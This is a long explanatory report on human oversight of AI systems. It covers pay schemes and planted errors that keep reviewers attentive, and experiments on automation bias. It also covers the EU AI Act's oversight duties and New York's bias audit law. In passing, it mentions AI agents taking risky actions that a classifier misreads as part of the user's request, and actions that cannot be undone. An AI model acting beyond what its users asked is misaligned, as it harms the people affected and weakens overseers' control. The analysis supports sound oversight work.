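| 0.01 | 50 | 49.75 | 50 | 9,950 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 499.75 | 5 | 999,500 |

The units are arbitrary, but half effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 per task in the same units. She earns so much more than that because the reward is the same whether she corrected the answer or the AI already had it right. Each tenfold improvement in the AI raises the pay per task about tenfold and cuts the number of errors caught to a tenth, so the pay per error caught rises about a hundredfold.

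Yin and colleagues prove two theorems about a reviewer who cares only about her average earnings. The first covers pay that rises linearly with the number of correct answers. To keep her effort above any fixed level, the expected payment must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on that level. The second covers any rule that pays more for more correct answers and uses no other information about her work, including prizes for reaching a target and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. Under these rules, the payment must be at least C log(1/p). Both minimum payments grow without limit as p approaches zero, which is called incentive collapse.

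The second bound is much milder than the first. When the error rate falls from 0.1 to 0.001, 1/p rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. The proof also assumes that one payment rule must sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can in theory do better by rewarding large batches with no mistakes. At p = 0.001, a bonus of about 824 for 1,000 correct answers in a row leads the reviewer in the example to choose half effort, at an expected cost of 0.50 per task. But she would still lose the bonus about two times in five, largely through bad luck, and someone else would have to verify all 1,000 answers. If the AI made a tenth as many errors, the batch would have to grow to 10,000.

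### Spot checks, fines and bounties

Random spot checks save the employer the work of verifying every answer, but they don't restore the reviewer's incentive. If she checks one task in ten and pays R for each checked answer that is correct, the reviewer's effort falls to pR/10. To bring effort back to pR, she must make the reward ten times as large, which leaves expected pay the same as before. AI errors are just as rare in a random sample as in the work as a whole. At an error rate of 0.001, an employer who checks 1,000 answers will on average find one where the reviewer's attention could have made a difference.

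Fining reviewers for wrong answers would be cheaper than rewarding them for right ones. Yin and colleagues rule out fines by assuming that pay can never be negative, and their result depends on that assumption. In the example, a fixed wage of 0.375 per task with a fine of 500 for each wrong answer would create the same incentive as a reward of 500 for each right one, and would cost the employer only 0.125 per task on average. But few people would accept a job in which one missed error costs them the wages from more than 1,300 tasks. Dismissal and lawsuits can act like such fines, and they may lead a reviewer to protect herself by deferring to the AI or refusing the job.

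An employer could also pay the reviewer a bounty only for the real errors she finds. The theorems don't cover this scheme, because the payment depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as on whether the final answer was right. With a bounty of 500 and an error rate of 0.001, the reviewer again chooses half effort. She collects the bounty on one task in 2,000, so it costs the employer an average of 0.25 per task. If errors become rarer and the bounty rises in proportion, the average cost stays the same.

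Bounties attract false reports that someone must examine, as the curl project found. A reviewer paid by bounty may also go months without a payment, and anyone who dislikes that uncertainty will want more money. The employer also learns nothing about the errors the reviewer missed.

### Planting errors with known answers

A planted error, which Yin and colleagues call a sentinel task, keeps the bounty's low average cost and avoids most of these problems. The employer makes the AI's output wrong on a random share r of tasks and pays the reviewer a bonus b each time she corrects one. She knows r and b but can't tell which tasks have planted errors, so she has to treat them all alike. In the example, her effort becomes e = rb, which no longer depends on the AI's own error rate.

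If the employer plants errors in 5 percent of tasks and pays a bonus of 10 for each one caught, the reviewer's effort is 0.05 × 10, or one half. She catches half of the planted errors, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.25 per task. The bounty costs the same on average, but it pays her 500 once in 2,000 tasks instead of 10 about once in 40. The employer also knows how many errors were planted and can use that number to calculate the reviewer's catch rate.

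Planted errors keep the cost of a reviewer's attention from rising as the AI becomes more reliable, but that attention still catches fewer real errors. In 10,000 tasks at an error rate of 0.001, the reviewer would catch about five of the AI's real errors, and the employer would pay 2,500 in bonuses, or roughly 500 for each one caught. If the AI made a tenth as many errors, each real error caught would cost roughly 5,000. The employer would have to decide whether the remaining errors were serious enough to justify that cost.

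Each planted task also takes time away from real work. Yin and colleagues calculate the best share of planted tasks for data labelling, where people correct an AI's labels so that researchers can estimate a quantity such as an average. If reviewers receive a fixed fee of 0.25 per task and a bonus of 10, and preparing the planted tasks costs almost nothing, the best share is just under 5 percent.

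### What has to be true for planted errors to work

Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted errors without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make them. An employer can alter a correct AI output, which is easy to do in bulk but may leave signs of tampering. She can also reuse the AI's past mistakes that somebody later corrected. These look natural because they are real, but the supply is limited, and a much better AI may no longer make such mistakes.

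The incentive weakens gradually as reviewers get better at guessing which tasks are planted. A reviewer's effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely she thinks it is that the task is planted. If she puts that chance at 4 percent instead of 5, her effort in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can recognise every planted error at a glance, she has no reason to check anything else. Yin and colleagues add that it may do little harm if planted errors are easier to correct than natural ones, as long as finding them takes the same careful reading.

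The size of the planted errors also affects the catch rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 29 percent of two-point errors, 41 percent of three-point errors and 55 percent of four-point errors. Overall, they caught 44 percent of the errors and disagreed with 10 percent of the correct ratings. An employer who reports a high catch rate may therefore have careful reviewers or may have planted obvious errors. A regulator who required companies to report catch rates would also need to control how hard the planted errors were to catch.

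Someone has to remove the planted errors before they do harm. This is simple in data labelling, where the employer knows which answers to discard. Anthropic avoided the problem in its permission-prompt experiment by changing only the text on the screen. A defect planted in shared code is riskier, because a reviewer who misses it will approve it, and a colleague may build on it before anyone removes it. Planting a convincing error in the log of a fifty-step agent run would be harder still, because the later steps would have to be consistent with it.

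The model also assumes that enough effort will find any error. That seems doubtful, because most of the programmers who missed silent defects in finished code had checked more than the study required. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites earlier research in which performance pay improved quality only on tasks where extra effort made a difference. A bonus can persuade someone to run another test, but it doesn't help her choose the test that will expose the defect. And if she learns to look for the kinds of mistakes her employer usually plants, she may get worse at noticing others.

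Finally, the reviewers in the model care only about money and effort. Real reviewers may check because they take pride in their work or feel responsible for the people it affects, as curl's maintainers did. In such cases an employer has to pay less than the theorems imply. But she can't count on that pride lasting, because *When Thinking Pays Off* also cites evidence that working with AI often improves people's performance while reducing their intrinsic motivation, their interest in the work for its own sake.

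Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only with simulated reviewers, who responded to bonuses according to a formula. The data were real and included a survey on Americans' approval of messages from presidential candidates after the 2020 election. In the survey example, combining planted errors with a better choice of tasks to label cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80 percent. The scheme still did better than the alternatives when the simulated reviewers put in only a quarter to three quarters of the predicted effort. These results are reassuring about the statistics, but they don't show whether real people would respond to such bonuses, or for how long.

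### Planted threats in airport luggage

Airports have planted errors in the daily work of real inspectors for many years. Their method, threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, knife or other prohibited item into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, and the system records her answer and tells her whether she caught the planted item. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about proposals for radar monitors and industrial inspectors, whose work resembled that of Mackworth's radar watchers.

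Real bombs are so rare that a screener might never see one in her career. People are more likely to miss a target they seldom see, so the planted images help by making threats appear on her screen more often. The images also give her feedback she would otherwise rarely get. Such feedback seemed to help the programmers who searched for silent defects, too.

Researchers have used the recorded answers to study vigilance on the job instead of in a laboratory. CASRA (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation-security research centre, describes a study of airport checkpoint screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The initial drop was only 2 percent, but the decline got steeper as the shift went on. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection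 at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. An employer who planted errors in an AI agent's work could likewise use the results to find out how long reviewers stay attentive.

The images that airports plant to test screeners can also look unnatural, for example when a stored image of a weapon doesn't fit among the other objects in the bag. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (2025) tested security officers on planted images from an international airport because some of them look artificial, which could make the method less effective. A screener who learns to recognise badly inserted images will score well without necessarily getting better at finding real weapons.

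The airport studies support planted errors as a way to measure and train reviewers. They are weaker evidence for the payment scheme, because they don't test a bonus for each planted threat a screener catches. Weapons also have fairly stable shapes, so an airport can build a library of images and use it for years. An AI agent's mistakes depend on the task, so a company would need new planted errors whenever the agent or its work changed.

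Planted errors give legislators better evidence than an approval log does. A requirement for human approval usually produces a log, which can show that a named person approved 5,000 actions but not how often she would have stopped a mistake. Her employer can estimate that by planting errors and recording the share she catches.

### Whether a bonus makes people question the AI

Several recent experiments have tested whether people question wrong AI advice more often when they are paid for accuracy. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave let participants consult an AI while solving reasoning problems, and secretly varied whether its answers were right. In one study, some participants were paid for correct answers and told after each question whether they were right. According to Shimabukuro (2026), participants overrode 42.3 percent of the AI's wrong answers with the payment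 and feedback, compared with 20.0 percent without them. The improvement is large, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) treats it as an optimistic finding, but participants still failed to override more than half of the wrong answers. Because the payment and feedback came together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

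In the third of these experiments, participants saw the AI's advice whether or not they wanted it. They answered 7 percent of questions correctly without payments and 14 percent with them. But people who had no AI advice were right 27 percent of the time, with or without payments. When participants could choose whether to consult the AI, the payments made them consult it less often. In the experiment that included a reminder of the payments before every question, they asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3.

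The paid participants answered 16 percent of the questions correctly, declined to answer 8 percent, and got the other 76 percent wrong. Under the payment rule, they lost about 6 cents per question on average, and they would have lost nothing if they had never answered. The incentive made people somewhat more careful, but most still acted against their own financial interest. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger sums might work better. Also, nobody had told participants that the AI was bad at this kind of question.

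*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a smaller effect among people hired to rate items that an AI model had also rated. Among raters working without AI assistance, a bonus for accuracy raised scores on the items the model got wrong from 61.4 to 67.1 percent, which was barely statistically significant, and did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Even with the bonus, raters who saw the model's reasoning and rating, but not its confidence, did worse on the items it got wrong. Raters who were shown search results and evidence instead did not over-rely on the model in this way. The information an employer shows raters may therefore matter more than a bonus, at least one of this size.

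In all these experiments, especially the film experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good AI agent would be. The theory predicts that pay for accuracy should work best when the AI is often wrong, because checking then often changes the result. Its partial success suggests that reviewers respond to the error rate they believe the AI has, which may be much lower than the real one. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model people who divide their effort among projects according to how good they believe the AI is. In the model, a more capable AI always helps if people judge it accurately, but it can reduce the total output of people and AI together if they overrate it and withdraw too much effort.

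Planting errors avoids part of this problem, because the employer can tell reviewers how many to expect. With ordinary pay for accuracy, reviewers have to estimate the AI's error rate themselves, and they seldom find out when they have missed an error.

### Where the AI is likely to fail

Reviewers also need less pay if they know where to look. Suppose an AI errs on one task in 1,000 overall, but all its errors fall within an identifiable 1 percent of tasks. The reviewer can ignore the other 99 percent. On the tasks that remain, the AI is wrong one time in ten, so the reward needed for half effort is 5, as in the first row of the table, instead of 500. Knowledge at Wharton similarly concludes from Bastani and Cachon's work that companies do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others than with one that is equally reliable at everything.

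Some of this happens without any payment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. The best arrangement it identified was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost no benefit beyond that of dividing the cases. But the division works only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If auto mode referred only its uncertain cases to people, for example, they might never see the risky actions that it confidently misclassifies as part of the user's request.

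### Paying for the checking itself

An employer who can observe some of the checking could pay for the checking they observe instead of for results. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, give it to an AI and verify the output, or give it to an AI without checking. Her choice depends on how efficiently she does the work and how reliably she spots mistakes. A small difference in either ability can change her choice, so two nearly identical workers may treat the same AI's work very differently.

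In this model, a better AI can make things worse for the employer. When Huang and colleagues raised the AI's success rate from 65 to 70 percent, some workers who were efficient at the task but poor at spotting mistakes stopped doing the work themselves and accepted the AI's output unchecked. This benefited the workers but hurt their employer, who had more to lose from mistakes.

Huang and colleagues then add a reward of γs, where s is the worker's verification effort and γ is the rate the employer pays for it. Their example sets γ at 0.2, which covers a fifth of the cost of verifying. By their formulas, a worker of medium efficiency who gets no reward verifies the AI's output only if her ability to spot mistakes is above about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward lowers that threshold to about 0.14, so more workers verify and fewer produce worse work with the AI than without it. But workers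 below the new threshold still check nothing, and the employer also pays those who would have verified anyway. The figures come from an illustrative example, so they show how the effect works but not how large it would be in a real company.

The reward also depends on observing effort that improves detection. To show how to fit their model to data, Huang and colleagues use the records of one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases both with and without an AI. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it matched the experts' on all 14 possible findings. The clinician was right in 44.7 percent of cases alone and 39.5 percent with the AI, while the AI alone was right in 36.8 percent. From these results and the time spent, Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician put in about 90 percent of the maximum verification effort but detected only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. One clinician and 38 cases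 can't establish a general rate, and the inference assumes that all the extra time went into verifying. Still, by these estimates, an employer who paid this clinician for time spent checking would have paid nearly the full reward for very little error detection.

Other visible signs of effort, such as the keystrokes of the programmers looking for silent defects, have the same weakness. Paying reviewers for finding planted errors comes closer to what the employer wants, because they have to find a mistake to earn the money. It also avoids the conflict of interest that made Chan's loan officers avoid an AI's reasons, since the reviewers earn more by looking. Outside auditors raise a further difficulty, because the company they examine often chooses and pays them.

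## The European Union's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the companies that build and use some AI systems to arrange for people to oversee those systems, and it lists what those people must be able to do. For these systems, the Act takes away an employer's choice not to pay for careful checking. No employer has had to comply yet, because the Union postponed the rules in July 2026, but the text is detailed enough to show which parts of oversight a law can secure.

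### Systems that need an overseer

The duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some of these are safety components of products that have their own safety laws, such as equipment for robot-assisted surgery. The rest appear in a list of sensitive uses. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the European market are high-risk.

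That list does not normally include coding agents or assistants that tidy a mailbox, so these rules would not have covered Summer Yue's email agent. They would cover a similar agent if a company used it to screen job applicants. The classification depends on what the system is for, so it can include a simple scoring program and exclude an agent that works for hours without supervision.

### What providers and deployers owe

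Article 14 sets out the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which shows the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to set up, or do both. They have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

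- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the possibility of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers that use a system to help make decisions about people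 in the listed areas must tell those people. Otherwise, deployers can organise oversight as they like.

The two articles require the provider to make it possible for the overseer to override the system, and her employer to give her the authority to do so, but neither imposes a duty on the overseer herself. If she approves everything without reading it, it is not clear from the text that anyone has broken the law.

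### Two people for one identification

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose each rejects 60 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 16 percent of false matches get past both (0.4 × 0.4). If the same resemblances always fool both, 40 percent get through, the same as with one reviewer. Two people looking at the same pair of photographs will probably let through more than 16 percent. The word "separately" is important because a second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match may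 be inclined to agree.

The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if European or national law considers the second check disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception may remove the check where a mistake does the most harm.

### New dates and missing standards

The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. There are therefore no inspections or fines under Articles 14 and 26 to learn from, and any judgement of these articles has to rest on their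 text and on experiments.

Many high-risk systems will remain exempt for longer, because the Act applies to a system put on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could use a hiring tool released in early 2027 for years without having to appoint a trained overseer, although providers that often redesign their products will lose the exemption sooner.

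The same amendment weakened a more general training duty. The Act used to require all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The European Parliament and Council explain that the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for small companies. Article 26 still separately requires training for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

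The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, so for many companies the standard will matter more in practice than the article. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the work. A year later they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to be more open about how these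 standards are developed.

The standard on human oversight is a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published it in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and opened it to public comment until October. Its table of contents lists overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias and ways to keep the two reviewers of a biometric match independent of each other. But DIN describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may be less useful to an employer that only buys a system.

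Official guidance on the duties is also incomplete. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that guidelines on the obligations will follow. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has its own guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*. The Act does not specify how many systems one person may oversee or how much time she needs for each decision.

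### What an inspector can check

An inspector could verify much of this by reading documents or trying out the system. The table lists the main duties, the evidence a deployer or provider could produce for each, and what would remain unknown.

| Duty | Evidence an inspector can examine | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a person | Appointment letter, staff rota | Whether she does the work |
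| Competence and training | Qualifications, course records, test scores | Whether she can spot this system's mistakes |
| Authority | Written power to override or suspend | Whether she would risk annoying her manager |
| Support | Staffing levels, hours set aside for review | Whether she is alert during those hours |
| Stop function | A demonstration | Whether she would use it in time |
| Logs | Stored files covering six months | Whether anyone has read them |
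| Awareness of automation bias | Warnings on the screen, training material | Whether she thinks of it when she approves something |
| Power to disagree | An override button, a count of overrides | Whether she overrides for good reasons |

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the law can secure causal power and do a lot for epistemic access. A workload limit would help with self-control, but the Act mentions only "necessary support". It cannot oblige anyone to intend to find mistakes.

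Records are better evidence of bad oversight than of good oversight. If an overseer approved 200 complicated benefit decisions one second apart, she did not read them, but ten-minute gaps would not prove that she did, because she may have spent the time on something else. An inspector who treats a log, a course certificate and a stop button as proof of oversight will therefore pass some arrangements in which nobody is checking anything.

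### Can a law require awareness?

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is the Act's most direct attempt to regulate how overseers think. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how the duty might work. As far as they know, no earlier European law named a cognitive bias, and the drafting history does not explain why the legislators chose this one.

People are also prone to algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate, which the Act does not mention. A provider that wants to be safe might therefore design a system to make overseers doubt it, for instance by displaying warnings about its reliability. Overseers would then reject more wrong recommendations but also more correct ones, which would harm the deployer and perhaps the applicant. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may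 reflect a preference for human mistakes over mistakes that come from leaving decisions to machines.

A more practical problem is that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for overseers' awareness of automation bias, and the provider is the wrong company, or at least not the only right one. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the bias also depends on tiredness, workload, training and whether the overseer has to answer for her decisions, and the deployer controls most of these. Article 26, which covers deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the training and support it requires should include measures against the bias, because the two articles belong together.

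They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as only requiring them to give notice. A provider could easily add a warning about over-reliance on AI to the manual and document having done so. The warning would probably achieve little, since Skitka's students relied too much on their automated aid even though they knew it could err.

Laux and Ruschemeier reject this minimal reading. Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", so in their view an ineffective warning does not satisfy it. Their reading gives the article more force, but a court might not accept it. The text requires providers to enable people to remain aware, and only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A provider's lawyers could argue that this is a duty to help people remain aware without guaranteeing that they will.

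Even on the stricter reading, an authority would struggle to prove a violation. One wrong decision does not show automation bias, since any reviewer makes mistakes. The authority would have to show a pattern over many decisions, and reconstructing the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions, the warnings and the timing of approvals.

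To identify a pattern of errors, somebody must also know the right answers. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research by Langer and colleagues. A provider states that its hiring system will select candidates from any group at no less than 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which breaks the provider's promise. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, so the deployer's overseer might reasonably see no unfairness. European discrimination law does not rely on a single percentage either. If the overseer accepts the list, it is hard to tell whether she was biased towards the machine or judged the case differently.

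Planted errors would help with both difficulties, at least where the right answer is clear, because the records from ordinary work would show a pattern without anyone having to reconstruct it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best standard, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to impose the cost. At a minimum, they want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change with the evidence. The draft standard has a heading on testing for automation bias. If the final version makes testing compulsory and specifies how difficult the test cases must be, inspectors will have a much closer measure of attention than a training certificate.

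Laux and Ruschemeier also point to a gap in the Act's definition of high-risk systems. A provider can decide that a system on the list of sensitive uses is not high-risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. The exemption assumes that the system will not sway a judgement the person has already formed. But in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, participants who answered first often gave up a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's recommendation.

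The General Data Protection Regulation, an older European law, gives more weight to who really made the decision, because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Union's highest court treated a credit score as such a decision if the lender's final choice depended decisively on it, even though a person formally made that choice. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer can satisfy Articles 14 and 26 and still be making automated decisions under the data protection law. Having a trained overseer with a working override button does not protect a bank if she follows the score every time, although someone would again have to prove that she does.

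### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

The Commission's research centre has tested whether professionals correct an AI system that discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

The applicants were real too. They were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They had also played a game in which they received money, saw it triple and chose how much to give back. The professionals then looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire for the adding task or to lend to. They earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums or returned more money.

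About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

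The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they had favoured women. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias. The European Commission (2025) concludes in its summary that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

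Participants often went against the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever AI they had. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. People overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, which affected their choices as much with an AI as without one. The discriminatory AI still shifted the overall outcome, because a small but consistent effect adds up over thousands of choices.

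The experienced professionals in this experiment had received a warning and an explanation, and they rejected the AI's advice very often. Their freedom to disagree did not protect the applicants, because the professionals used it for their own reasons. A log of the experiment would have impressed an inspector, and checking it for over-reliance, a risk the Act addresses, would not have revealed the problem.

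The participants, however, lacked some of what the Act requires. They had no training in overseeing this system, and nobody had given them the job of preventing discrimination. Their pay also depended on the applicant's performance, which created a conflict of interest like the one in Chan's loan experiment. The sums were small, averaging about four to six euros. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer, and they expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer advice on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A deployer could provide both without relying on the overseer's courage.

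### When oversight makes a flawed system acceptable

If overseers do not reliably correct an AI system, a law requiring them may do harm by reassuring everyone else. Ben Green made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. Such policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the research he reviews suggests that they mostly cannot. An agency can then introduce a flawed or controversial algorithm and answer critics by pointing to the official who has the final say. The policy makes the algorithm look legitimate without improving it, and that official may take the blame when something goes wrong.

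Green would instead require an agency to justify using any algorithm for this kind of decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting one. The public could examine both the justification and the evidence before the agency went ahead. An agency could not rely on its staff as a safeguard without showing that they notice wrong recommendations.

The Act contains a weaker version of this idea. Before using a high-risk system, certain deployers, including public bodies, must assess its effect on fundamental rights and describe how people will oversee it. Green would require them to prove that the oversight works. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to send the results to the supervisory authority.

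Defenders of the duty can reply that it changes how an organisation works even if individual overseers are fallible. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) lists accountability among the claims in the duty's favour, since it assigns oversight to particular people. A manager who must provide trained overseers has to find money for them. An overseer with legal backing can suspend a system without first persuading the sales department. Because deployers must tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case, a rejected applicant can ask who reviewed the decision, and complain to the authorities if nobody competent did.

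The Uber crash in Arizona is some evidence for this reply. Under a rule that required the necessary support, an inspector would have had grounds to object to Uber's one-person crews before anyone died, without having to know whether the driver was paying attention.

The disagreement depends largely on what would happen without the duty. If a bank would use a scoring system anyway, requiring a trained person with the power to override it can hardly make applicants worse off, unless the requirement leads the bank to neglect the system itself. But if the promise of human oversight persuades a council to buy a system it would otherwise have rejected, Green is right and the duty has done harm. His argument is strongest for governments, which he wrote about, because an agency can often keep its old procedure.

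Article 14 also treats oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. That order is sensible, but it leaves people to catch the errors that testing and design did not remove. Those errors are likely to be rare or hard to see, and people in the earlier experiments performed worst under those conditions. The hiring and lending experiment also supports Green's emphasis on fixing the system first, because removing gender from the AI's calculations reduced gender bias, while warning the people using it did not.

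### One overseer and thousands of actions

The Act's drafters seem to have had in mind an AI system that produces a score or a recommendation for a person to accept or reject. An AI agent for recruitment might instead open applications, look up former employers, rank candidates, arrange interviews and send rejections. If it took 10,000 actions a day, an overseer who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 28 hours to review them.

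Article 14 calls for oversight measures that suit the system's autonomy and does not require a person to approve each action. A provider could therefore combine fixed limits on what the agent may do with alerts, a stop function and later review of a sample of its work. This flexibility is a strength, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers blocked. But it also allows a provider to choose permission prompts, which produce a clear record of human approval.

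Other parts of the article fit agents less well. An overseer can disregard a credit score before anyone acts on it, but she can't recall an email that has reached 300 applicants or undo the disclosure of a confidential file to a stranger. Stopping an agent "in a safe state" is also harder than stopping a machine. If an agent halts after rejecting half of the candidates and before inviting the others, the hiring is left unfinished and someone has to find out which steps it completed. The provider would need to design the work in stages that can be undone, as Zhong and colleagues did for files.

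Providers must also identify the oversight measures before they sell the system, which is hard to do for an agent. The provider of a CV sorter knows what the output will be and where a person should look at it. An agent makes its plan only after the deployer has given it a goal, so its provider can't know in advance which of the thousands of steps will matter. Much of the responsibility for choosing the checkpoints will therefore fall on the deployer. Deployers may know little about how the agent works, and the draft standard does not primarily address them.

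The people who write the standards are aware of some of this. The draft on human oversight covers review after the fact, intervention in response to alerts and continuous monitoring, and it has a heading for cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The July 2026 amendment includes a list of technologies for the bodies that will assess high-risk systems, and it puts "Agentic AI" in a residual category for anything the other codes do not cover. According to Uuk, members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed in November whether AI agents should become one of the Forum's subjects.

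## Compulsory outside audits in New York and Gujarat

The European Union relies mainly on overseers who work for the company that uses an AI system, while New York City requires employers to bring in an outside auditor. The city's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to make independent bias audits of commercial AI systems compulsory. Unlike the European duties, it already has a track record, and few audits have appeared under it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors who measure factory pollution filed plenty of reports, but many were false until an experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

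### What New York's law requires

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that scores or ranks applicants, to decide whom to hire or promote. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor test whether the tool favours one sex or any racial or ethnic group, including combinations such as Hispanic women. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The tool's vendor has no duties under the law, although it often holds the data that the auditor needs.

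The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, their selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one, so the men's impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

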